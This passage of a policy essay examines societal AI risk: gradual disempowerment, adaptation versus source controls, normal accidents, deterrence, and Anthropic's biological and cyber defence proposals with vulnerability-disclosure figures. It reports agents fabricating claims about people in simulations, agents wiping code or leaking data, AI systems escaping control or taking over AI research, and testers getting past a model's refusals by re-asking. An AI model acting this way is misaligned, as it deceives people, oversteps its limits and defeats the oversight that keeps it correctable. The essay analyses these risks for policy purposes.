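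This is good evidence that a group can lose out when each member has a capable agent, but weaker evidence about whole societies. The settings were simulations designed to make users compete, the software release had only three scenarios, and even the clinic had at most 52 agents. AI judges decided what counted as consent or fabrication, and nobody checked their labels against human judgment, though the main outcomes came straight from the logs. Some agents also behaved badly, as more than half of the Claude teams' runs in the personal assistant setting included a made-up claim about someone. The evidence also doesn't imply that a country should route everything through one shared agent, since a single fault would then reach everybody.

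### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden leap in AI or any seizure of power. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by income tax, for example, has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems do most of the work, the government can raise its money from the firms that own those systems, and this reason weakens even if the constitution stays the same.

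*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument that people would lose their jobs and their say in business decisions, while AI-generated material would reshape culture and might manipulate its audience. On this argument, the state would become an effective AI-run bureaucracy without democratic participation. Losses in one area could also make losses in the others harder to resist. For instance, people who have no economic power and get their opinions from AI-made media would find it harder to win a political fight.

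*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with people who work alongside AI. If these human-AI teams win because they are faster, while the AI steers them away from what their human members value, important work could drift from human values even though people still nominally do it.

The main objection is that some people would still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear but points out that these owners would continue to draw a large income from their capital. They could keep up with the AI economy by having AI systems invest for them.

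This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. It applies less to most individuals because, according to the same essay, only a small fraction of humans would own that capital. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments or public payments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting them.

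*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, relies on politics instead and expects people to keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) asks who would enforce laws that protect people after they lost their bargaining power. Enforcement would have to come from another AI system that cares about humans or from a constraint built into the AI itself, so the protection would still depend on alignment.

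Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. People riot, strike, organise and change their minds. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters bargained over AI in 2023. He expects countries to follow different paths, with sharp conflicts along the way. He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is likely to be most effective early, while people still have work to withhold.

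Giving everyone a loyal personal AI would not be enough either. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that it would help a little, but that states and corporations also pursue goals of their own. Even a perfect adviser that could tell a citizen how to appeal a ministry's decision could not make the ministry depend on her.

### What makes a harm societal

Five features distinguish societal harm: scale, correlation, a lack of identifiable victims, delay and irreversibility. A harm need not have all five. The flash crash had scale and correlation, but it was over in minutes and was reversible.

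Scale can change the kind of harm as well as the amount. Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, and that person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies persuade a million people on the same day, the park becomes unbearable. Each copy's advice is harmless on its own, so a tester with one copy and one user would find nothing wrong.

Correlation means that failures happen together. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its AI system on any given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its system whether the hospitals use separate systems or share one, so a regulator who looked only at the average failure rate would see no difference. But when separate systems fail independently, the other hospitals can nearly always take the affected hospital's patients. If the hospitals share one system,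 all 100 lose it at once about every 100 days, and none can take the others' patients.

People don't complain about a harm when they don't know it has happened to them, or when each has lost too little to act. In these cases, the number of complaints is a poor guide to the size of the problem. A doctrine needs someone whose job is to look for harm that nobody has reported.

Delay allows harm to become part of ordinary life. Critch and Russell compare such harm to small amounts of lead in food, which go unnoticed in any one meal but build up over years. Kolt cites David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to change while it is new and nobody can foresee its social effects, but slow and expensive to change once those effects are clear. Monitoring therefore has to begin before there is proof of harm, so that there are earlier figures for comparison.

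Irreversibility should carry the most weight in setting priorities, because a society can't learn from a mistake if it has no way to correct it. Kolt gives the example of an attack on AI systems that control aviation, on the scale of 9/11 or greater, that sets off a war. No payment could make up for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it. By that test, the wrong result in the election example is serious but reversible, as long as voters can remove the winner next time and the chatbot no longer favors one side.

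## Why not rely on making AI models safe?

If developers could make AI models safe and keep dangerous ones away from criminals, society would have much less to prepare for. Much of the work on advanced AI aims at this. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter users' requests and models' answers, and sometimes withhold a model from release. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures capability-modifying interventions because they change what AI systems can do or who can use them.

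They want to complement these controls with adaptation, which starts once a capability has spread. Climate policy makes the same division between mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

### Why controls at the source weaken

Better algorithms and chips keep making it cheaper to train an AI system to a given level of capability. As more organisations can afford to do so, a rule that applies above a fixed level has to cover more developers, perhaps eventually including private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider policing all of them impractical and undesirable.

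Suppose a government licenses every model that can plan an attack on a water company. In the first year it supervises three developers, but five years later 300 developers, some of them abroad, can build such a model. Licensing only the three most capable developers would be more feasible, but the other 297 could then sell unlicensed models that can plan the same attack.

Technical safeguards fail in other ways. Some developers leave them out, as the French company Mistral did with some of its open-weight models so that users could test their own safeguards. A small team with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and users without the weights can sometimes bypass the safeguards with prompts. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did within a week of Meta offering them to researchers on request.

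Even a safeguard that works limits legitimate uses of a model. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a medical student or a vaccine researcher.

### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages, with a chance to intervene just before each one. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to trick a particular person.

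| Stage | In the example | How to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Train it to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Release it gradually, through an interface the company controls |
| Use | They write to the staff of an arms manufacturer | **Avoid:** make staff contact details hard to find and punish offenders |
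| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminals reach secret files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | **Remedy:** mix false documents in with the real ones |

The first two interventions modify capabilities, and the last three are adaptation. "Remedy" is a slightly misleading name, because most remedies work only if somebody has prepared them in advance. In this example, the false documents have to be on the server before the break-in.

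Together, the layers can provide good protection even if each is mediocre. Suppose avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops four in five of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from each success. Total damage then falls to 5% of what it would have been (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). But this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same AI model.

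### A case without an attacker

One of the paper's three worked cases is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. As in Critch and Russell's story of the automated companies, nobody means any harm. Companies, governments and armed forces hand over decisions to AI because each step passes a simple cost-benefit test. When the systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check, these organizations bring in AI auditors, which makes them even more dependent on AI.

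The initial harm is that AI systems make high-stakes decisions on their own and on a large scale, with nobody able to oversee them. They could make a series of bad decisions, even if they do better than people on average. For example, a military system might escalate a conflict that a human commander would have defused. At worst, if the systems pursue goals incompatible with human interests, they could cause an existential catastrophe.

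To avoid this, governments could keep AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. Defences include audits, whistleblower protection and requiring a human decision at critical points. A 2023 US bill, for example, would have required human control over nuclear launches. An agency could also remove a harmful AI system from a role such as running a company, the way competition authorities break up business arrangements that hurt consumers.

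Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim they would work. The person making the human decision could end up like Smuha's overworked welfare official, who signs whatever the system recommends. The remedy works only if an agency can still judge the AI's decisions without AI and people can still take over the job, and a society may have lost both abilities by the time it needs them.

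Adaptation therefore has to be continuous. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. They also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after the damage was widely understood.

### What has happened to costs since 2024

The paper was published in 2024, and its evidence on cost was already a little old. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

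Newer figures are consistent with this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many, yet it scores 146 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4. That 20-point gap compares with about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Computation is only part of the cost, since a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments.

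Running a model has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100–200 in a year and $10–40 in two. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, but it used the price per unit of text. Gundlach and colleagues used the price of the whole job, which is a better measure because newer models often produce far more text to reach an answer.

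They also found that the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. Together, the findings fit the argument of Bernardi and colleagues but also limit it. Any fixed capability soon becomes cheap, but the newest ones are expensive to use and probably start out with a few rich companies. Controls at the source are therefore most practical when a capability is new.

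### How long the controls last

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them an average of 4 months behind the best closed models. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives 6 to 7 months for October. That figure suggests that open models are still close behind, but AISI and Epoch use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

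AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, they asked again a few times. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the test. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company.

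AISI calls the gap "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On this view, keeping a model closed is worthwhile even if the protection lasts only months, as long as defenders use that time.

People disagree about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic's argument is stronger for now, since Hugging Face is an AI company and most hospitals have nothing like its technical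 staff. But money and planning can help hospitals respond faster.

### Normal accidents

Jackson gives another reason for resilience, which applies even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. He takes it from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are. The parts of these systems can interact in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, so there is little spare time or capacity to notice an error and stop it.

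Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent orders 5,000 pumps when it needs 5. The supplier's agent accepts, buys steel and books lorries. The bank's agent spots an unusual payment and freezes the manufacturer's account, which is also used to pay its staff. Only the first agent made a mistake, but within minutes hundreds of people are missing their wages. Engineers could add a check for this sequence afterwards, but they can't list every sequence in advance. Limiting the number of orders per hour, which Jackson suggests, would loosen the coupling and give a person time to notice.

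Jackson cites recent cases in which agents wiped a company's code or leaked sensitive information. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

Most of these incidents did little damage and hurt mainly the people or firms that caused them, so they don't show that large accidents are inevitable. The prediction of large accidents comes from Perrow's theory, which is hard to disprove because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The theory is still a sensible basis for planning, because companies are putting AI agents into power, finance and transport systems that were already complex.

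### Four futures between abundance and extinction

Jackson thinks debate has concentrated too much on the extremes. He describes four futures in between, all of which assume AI brings large benefits. In each future, AI incidents, which he compares to fires, destroy a different share of those benefits.

- **Significant net benefit.** Small fires break out now and then, but rarely spread.
- **Small net benefit.** Fires are larger or more frequent and use up most of the gains.
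- **Small net cost.** In this "wildfire" world the damage exceeds the benefits, and firms often suffer from incidents that others caused.
- **Significant net cost.** A "firestorm" does far more damage than AI does good, though it stops short of destroying humanity.

In each of them, Jackson argues, success should be measured by net benefit, which is AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He compares the competition to develop the most advanced AI to a sprint and the years of using it afterwards to a marathon, which a country can lose even after winning the sprint if its losses from incidents are too large.

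In an example with invented numbers, country A gains 100 a year from AI and loses 30 to incidents, so it keeps 70. Country B starts three years later. It also gains 100 a year, but it is better prepared and loses only 10, so it keeps 90. By *t* years after A starts, A has accumulated 70*t* and B has 90(*t* − 3). These totals are equal when 70*t* = 90*t* − 270. That happens after 13.5 years, when each country has 945, and B is ahead from then on.

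The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | When B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 years |
| Both discount future gains by 5% a year | About 19.4 years |
| B's preparations cost 10 a year once it starts | 24 years |
| A's incidents also cost B 10 a year from the beginning | 27 years |
| B's incident costs are only 5% lower than A's | 143 years |
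| A keeps an extra 20 a year for having been first | Never |

In Jackson's illustration, the latecomer wins with a cost advantage of just 5% because he sets the cost of incidents close to the benefits of AI. If incidents used up 90 of every 100 units the early adopter gained, a 5% advantage would put the latecomer ahead in less than ten years. A small edge in resilience is therefore enough to overtake quickly only if AI's benefits barely exceed the cost of incidents. In milder futures, where incidents use up a smaller share of the benefits, a latecomer needs a large edge or a long time.

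The example also assumes that being first brings no lasting advantage. A country that used its three years to lock in customers, or to build still better AI, might never lose its lead. The example leaves out harm that reaches the latecomer before it adopts AI, although such harm would be expected in a wildfire world, where incidents spread across borders. It also assumes that neither country suffers a catastrophe after which there are no more gains or losses to add up.

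Net benefit is also a total, so it can rise while some people lose. Jackson acknowledges that he doesn't address who gains and who loses. This omission matters because critics argue that resilience shifts the burdens of AI onto the public.

Even so, the argument may persuade governments that don't put safety first, such as those of the US and China, because it gives them a selfish reason to prepare. According to Jackson, the US AI Action Plan presents developing and deploying AI quickly as the way to gain national advantage. China's latest five-year plan includes a system for managing AI risks but doesn't present it as a source of advantage.

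### Agreement between people who expect different futures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend resilience even though they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Jackson, who plans for AI that may far exceed human abilities, also recommends resilience, as do Bernardi and colleagues, who include existential catastrophe among the possible results.

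Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a societal approach to safety because the risks of AI are so uncertain. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so experts' estimates are personal judgments. Basing policy on a compromise between forecasts doesn't work either, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. For example, allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI makes it easier for governments to watch them, but it also gives those companies more power and makes their few models shared weak points. Windows was a similar weak point in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect a great number of computers.

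They therefore look for measures that help whichever forecast is right. These include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems and getting defenders to adopt AI. They also favour, more cautiously, measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging open-weight models. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently.

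That last condition is hard to meet for open-weight models. Nobody can recall the copies, so open release is the one part of this programme that a government can't test and then withdraw.

Advocates of resilience also disagree about controls at the source. Bernardi and colleagues want to keep them, and consider removing dangerous knowledge from a model to be one of the safeguards that are harder to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor classify the same technique as nonproliferation, meaning an attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They oppose most such measures because enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian as costs fell.

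### Putting states and weapons first

Other writers start with national security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put deterrence between states first. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will fear that it might succeed, or that it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The rivals can hack the project or, if that fails, attack its data centres. A country that expects this response has a reason not to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

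The second aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and having AI companies block misuse. The third is national competitiveness, which includes making chips domestically and keeping politics stable as machines take over jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues give adaptation a smaller role partly because they think attackers have the advantage. A new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and infrastructure often runs on software that its operators haven't updated for years. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in cybersecurity, tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. Both views can be right about different systems. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that a frequently updated program such as the Chrome browser is much easier to defend than a water plant. Part of the attacker's advantage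 therefore comes from slow repairs, which adaptation can speed up.

Deterrence by sabotage would also make resilience more necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, which would protect city residents if a data centre were attacked. A distant hospital that relies on that data centre for its records could still lose access to them.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, ask for changes as deep as those of the early nuclear age, when the United States built up its scientific and military programmes, negotiated arms control, adopted deterrence and prepared civilian protections such as bunkers. All three are linked to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that defence planning depends on how fast weapons can be built and how fast science advances, and that AI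 is greatly speeding up science. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, predictions of protein structure would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold only in the 2070s. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020; it is due in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century.

Generous and colleagues are less confident about protecting the public. If AI lets small groups make powerful weapons, they see three options: stockpiling countermeasures around the country, putting safeguards on AI, and working harder to stop people from acquiring weapons. They doubt all three because governments dislike paying for protection against threats that may never appear, AI safeguards break easily, and the United States can't control what other countries release.

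They also note that deterrence fails if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, and that it may not work at all on an AI system that has escaped human control and doesn't respond to threats. To prepare for that case, they want trained teams and resources in place. Their main practical proposal is a large AI computing facility for national laboratories like their own, so they have a stake in it. The facility wouldn't solve the problem of protecting the public, and they don't claim that it would.

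### Harms that a society cannot absorb

The main objection to resilience is that it assumes people will survive to recover. A city can repair its power grid, but it can't bring back people killed by an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. People may have only one chance to keep control of that process, because if they lose it, they may have no way to return to a safer arrangement.

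The objection applies to the example of countries A and B, which leaves out catastrophes that would end everything for both. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1% each year, the chance of getting through the 13.5 years until B takes the lead would be about 87%, however well B had prepared for ordinary incidents. Net benefit is a reasonable way to compare recoverable losses, but it can't determine how much risk of an unrecoverable loss is acceptable.

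Perrow's theory doesn't justify relying on resilience here either. Even if serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, planning to recover from them makes sense only where recovery is possible. Perrow himself wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their inevitable risks outweighed the benefits.

Bernardi and colleagues accept part of the objection, warning that some risks could do permanent damage if they go unchecked even temporarily. Besides recovery, their framework includes avoidance and defence, which both act before the harm occurs. For biological weapons, these include controls on dangerous materials and equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such controls work whether a terrorist learned the method from an AI model or from the internet. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a society can rely on remedies after the harm, but it doesn't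 apply to much of adaptation.

The case for relying on making models safe is stronger when an AI system could outwit any attempt to contain it. Generous and colleagues found no existing defence posture for such an opponent, and a team that responds after the system escapes might be too late. If such systems are possible, most of the protection has to come from decisions about whether to build them and how to test them first. Governments can still regulate those decisions while only a few companies can afford to develop the most advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a danger that reasonable people dispute. That is a good argument against banning ordinary uses of AI, but a weaker one against requiring safety tests from a handful of very large companies, especially if a mistake might be permanent.

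For dangers that a society can learn to block, timing matters most. Suppose that a country needs 24 months to install reliable screening for engineered pathogens, and that open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones after 6 months. If the country waits until a closed model can help design such a pathogen, it will spend 18 months exposed to anyone who can download the open version. It can close that gap by starting 18 months earlier, based on a forecast, or by persuading or requiring developers to withhold the weights until the screening is ready. Starting early is less burdensome if the forecast is right, and if the forecast is wrong, the screening would still catch pathogens designed without AI. Withholding the weights works only if every developer with a capable enough model complies, including those abroad.

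## What would the doctrine require against AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks?

The most detailed list of defences for a country to build before dangerous AI abilities spread appears to be Part 2 of the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published in June 2026. The defences it lists against biological and cyber attacks would help no matter which AI model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

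Anthropic sells AI, and some of its proposals would help its business. These include public funding for partnerships between AI developers and biodefence researchers, and legal protection for developers that share information about threats. Most of its proposals, such as those for respirators and spare parts for water plants, would not.

Anthropic gives no costs for the measures and doesn't rank them. It also calls its agenda for loss of control and automated AI research "less mature". For those dangers it suggests little more than building the capacity to detect AI systems that act outside their developers' control and contain or shut them down.

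### Preventing and detecting an outbreak

Some companies make DNA to order for researchers, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make it on site. Anthropic wants governments to require these companies and the machines' manufacturers to screen each requested sequence for known or predicted hazards. They would also have to verify the identity of anyone who requests a flagged sequence, so that a vaccine laboratory could still get it but an unknown customer could not. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, which is the main argument for making it a legal requirement and for getting other countries to do the same.

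Pathogen-agnostic surveillance can detect a new pathogen, which an ordinary medical test misses because it looks for one named pathogen. The surveillance system reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a swab from a hospital patient, and flags anything unfamiliar or spreading fast. If infections double every four days, an alarm raised 12 days earlier lets officials act when there are one eighth as many infections. They lose that advantage if they then take 12 days to decide what to do.

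Attribution means working out who was responsible for an attack. Investigators can compare a pathogen's genome with reference databases. Anthropic also wants accredited laboratories, forensic teams ready to travel, and channels for sharing evidence across borders. Attribution doesn't protect anyone from infection, but it may deter a government that fears retaliation, and it could clear an innocent country before a crisis gets worse. It won't deter someone who doesn't mind being caught. Anthropic says attribution would underwrite "deterrence-by-denial", but that term normally means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, whereas attribution deters through the threat of punishment.

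### Keeping a country running during an outbreak

Anthropic wants governments to stockpile respirators, especially reusable ones, for essential workers. One reusable respirator can replace many disposable masks, so a stockpile lasts longer. Respirators also protect critical functions. If power station staff can work safely, the hospitals that depend on the station keep their electricity.

Cleaner indoor air means people breathe in less of a pathogen. The usual methods are ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. Anthropic would start with places such as hospitals, schools, transit hubs and public utilities.

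In an example with invented numbers, each infected person infects three others, so one case leads to 243 cases in the fifth round of infection. If cleaner air prevents 40% of infections, each person infects 1.8 others and the fifth round has about 19 cases. The outbreak still grows, but hospitals have more time. If respirators and other precautions then halve the remaining transmission, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Real gains would probably be smaller, because people also infect one another at home.

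Adaptable vaccine platforms let a manufacturer change the part of a vaccine that targets a particular pathogen while keeping most of the production process. Even so, about 11 months passed between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020 and the authorisation of the first mRNA vaccine. Anthropic wants to shorten that wait with spare manufacturing capacity, stockpiled ingredients and clinical trial protocols written in advance. It also wants more research on broad-spectrum antivirals, which doctors might be able to use before anyone has identified the pathogen.

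### What the biological defences are worth

Most of these measures are worth having even without AI, because they also protect against natural pandemics. Cleaner air could also reduce flu every winter. Attribution is less useful against natural outbreaks, though it could help establish whether an outbreak was natural.

Their costs and effects are much less certain, and Anthropic gives no estimate of either. Governments could learn more before an attack by installing air filters in a random half of a group of schools and comparing sick days over a winter. The trial would show what the filters cost and give a rough idea of their benefit, though not how they would perform against an engineered pathogen.

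Attackers would probably benefit from AI before most defenders did. AI can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to patients. Respirators and clean air avoid this delay because they work even against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, which is a good reason to pay for them first. Anthropic points out that stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, so they can't be set up in a crisis.

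### Utilities, old systems and spare hardware

Anthropic's cyber measures start from a familiar problem, which is that many water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives, school districts and regional hospitals can't afford to defend themselves. It proposes sending engineers to work with them on site, along with regional security centres that several operators share. The engineers would begin with the basics:

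- listing all the equipment an operator has,
- installing security updates promptly, and
- keeping control systems away from the internet.

One tool for the last job is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A pumping station can then report its water pressure to head office, but nobody can use the same connection to send the pump a command.

Legacy systems need a different remedy because their manufacturers may no longer issue updates. Anthropic would require manufacturers to publish the date when support ends. Operators would get money to find and isolate unsupported systems and then replace them, starting with those that are most exposed or would do the most damage if they failed. If nobody replaces these systems, finding flaws faster could make matters worse, because publishing a flaw in a controller that nobody can update mostly helps attackers.

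The reserve of control hardware would be used after an attack succeeds. It would include protective relays, which cut the power when there is a fault on the grid, and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. These can take a long time to replace, and an attack on several utilities at once would leave the utilities competing for the same parts. The spares would have to fit each operator's equipment, and a spare with the same flaw as the original could fail the same way.

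All of this would be useful even without AI, because criminals were attacking hospitals and city governments long before AI could help much, and a storm can also destroy a relay. But here AI probably helps attackers before it helps defenders. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) says AI does the most harm to systems that are easy to attack and slow to fix, such as industrial controllers, medical devices and the old software in much of government and banking.

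The only large sum on offer so far comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September the company committed $1 billion to help defend essential services. The commitment consists of subsidised access to its models, training, technical support and partnerships. Because part of it is a discount on OpenAI's own products, the total is a poor measure of what defending a water utility costs. Axios adds that many operators need more staff who understand both the physical equipment and the digital threats to it.

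### A target of seven days

Someone who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, called a patch, and the flaw later gets a public record with a CVE number. The customary wait before publication is 90 days from the report, or about 45 days from the patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's update on its own search for flaws.

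Anthropic's framework asks governments to fund a system that can handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of vulnerability disclosures, each in less than seven days. The volume is rising. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI site, also gives a lower count of 97,664, which is still twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

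If disclosures kept growing as they did from January to August, they would reach ten times August's level in about 21 months and a hundred times in about three and a half years. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that far ahead, but they are enough to make planning for a tenfold increase reasonable.

People could not check that many reports by hand. Assuming, for illustration, that each report took four hours, ten times August's volume would occupy about 2,700 full-time staff, and a hundred times about 27,000. The true load would be higher, because false reports and duplicates take time to check but never get a CVE number. The target therefore depends on AI that can find flaws and also check reports reliably.

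Anthropic doesn't define "turnaround", and how hard the target is to meet depends on the definition. An agency might well be able to check a report and pass it to the right maintainer within a week. But it can't write a patch for software it doesn't control, or install one at a water plant that runs day and night. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch.

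Even seven days may be too slow once a flaw is public. Raieste and colleagues cite data on widely exploited flaws from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. The average time from publication to attack fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, and attacks now sometimes come before publication. Maintainers can have a patch ready before they announce a flaw, but users still have to install it.

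### What happened to flaws that AI found

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and keeps a public ledger of its findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The number of fixes had risen by 15 since 8 September, and at that rate fixing the remaining flaws would take almost 50 years.

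That is too pessimistic, because VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, itself traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. The ledger also more than doubled over those two months, so many maintainers probably had not yet had the customary 90 days to act on their reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

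Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard, which put the number of patched flaws at 629 on the same date.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that AI found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
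| Patched | 629 |

Even on this more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

The largest drop comes before maintainers hear anything, because the security firms had checked only a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck. This supports its call for a bigger disclosure system, but such a system could also shift the checking to maintainers, as happens when Anthropic sends reports without review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but minor.

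The security firms' figures look much better, since they confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A correct finding may therefore give a maintainer nothing useful to do. A faster system should be judged by how many important flaws users get rid of, rather than by how many reports it produces.

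### Most flaws are never used

According to KIberblick's article on the 100,000 CVEs, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady. This makes the rise in recorded flaws less alarming, but attackers would still exploit more flaws as the total grows. At that rate, they would exploit about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of the first 100,222 recorded in 2026.

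Google's count of exploited flaws is much lower, presumably because it uses a stricter definition, but it is also rising. Greig reports 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers exploiting known, dangerous flaws faster. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which shows them what the patch repaired. If so, each patch increases the risk to people who haven't installed it.

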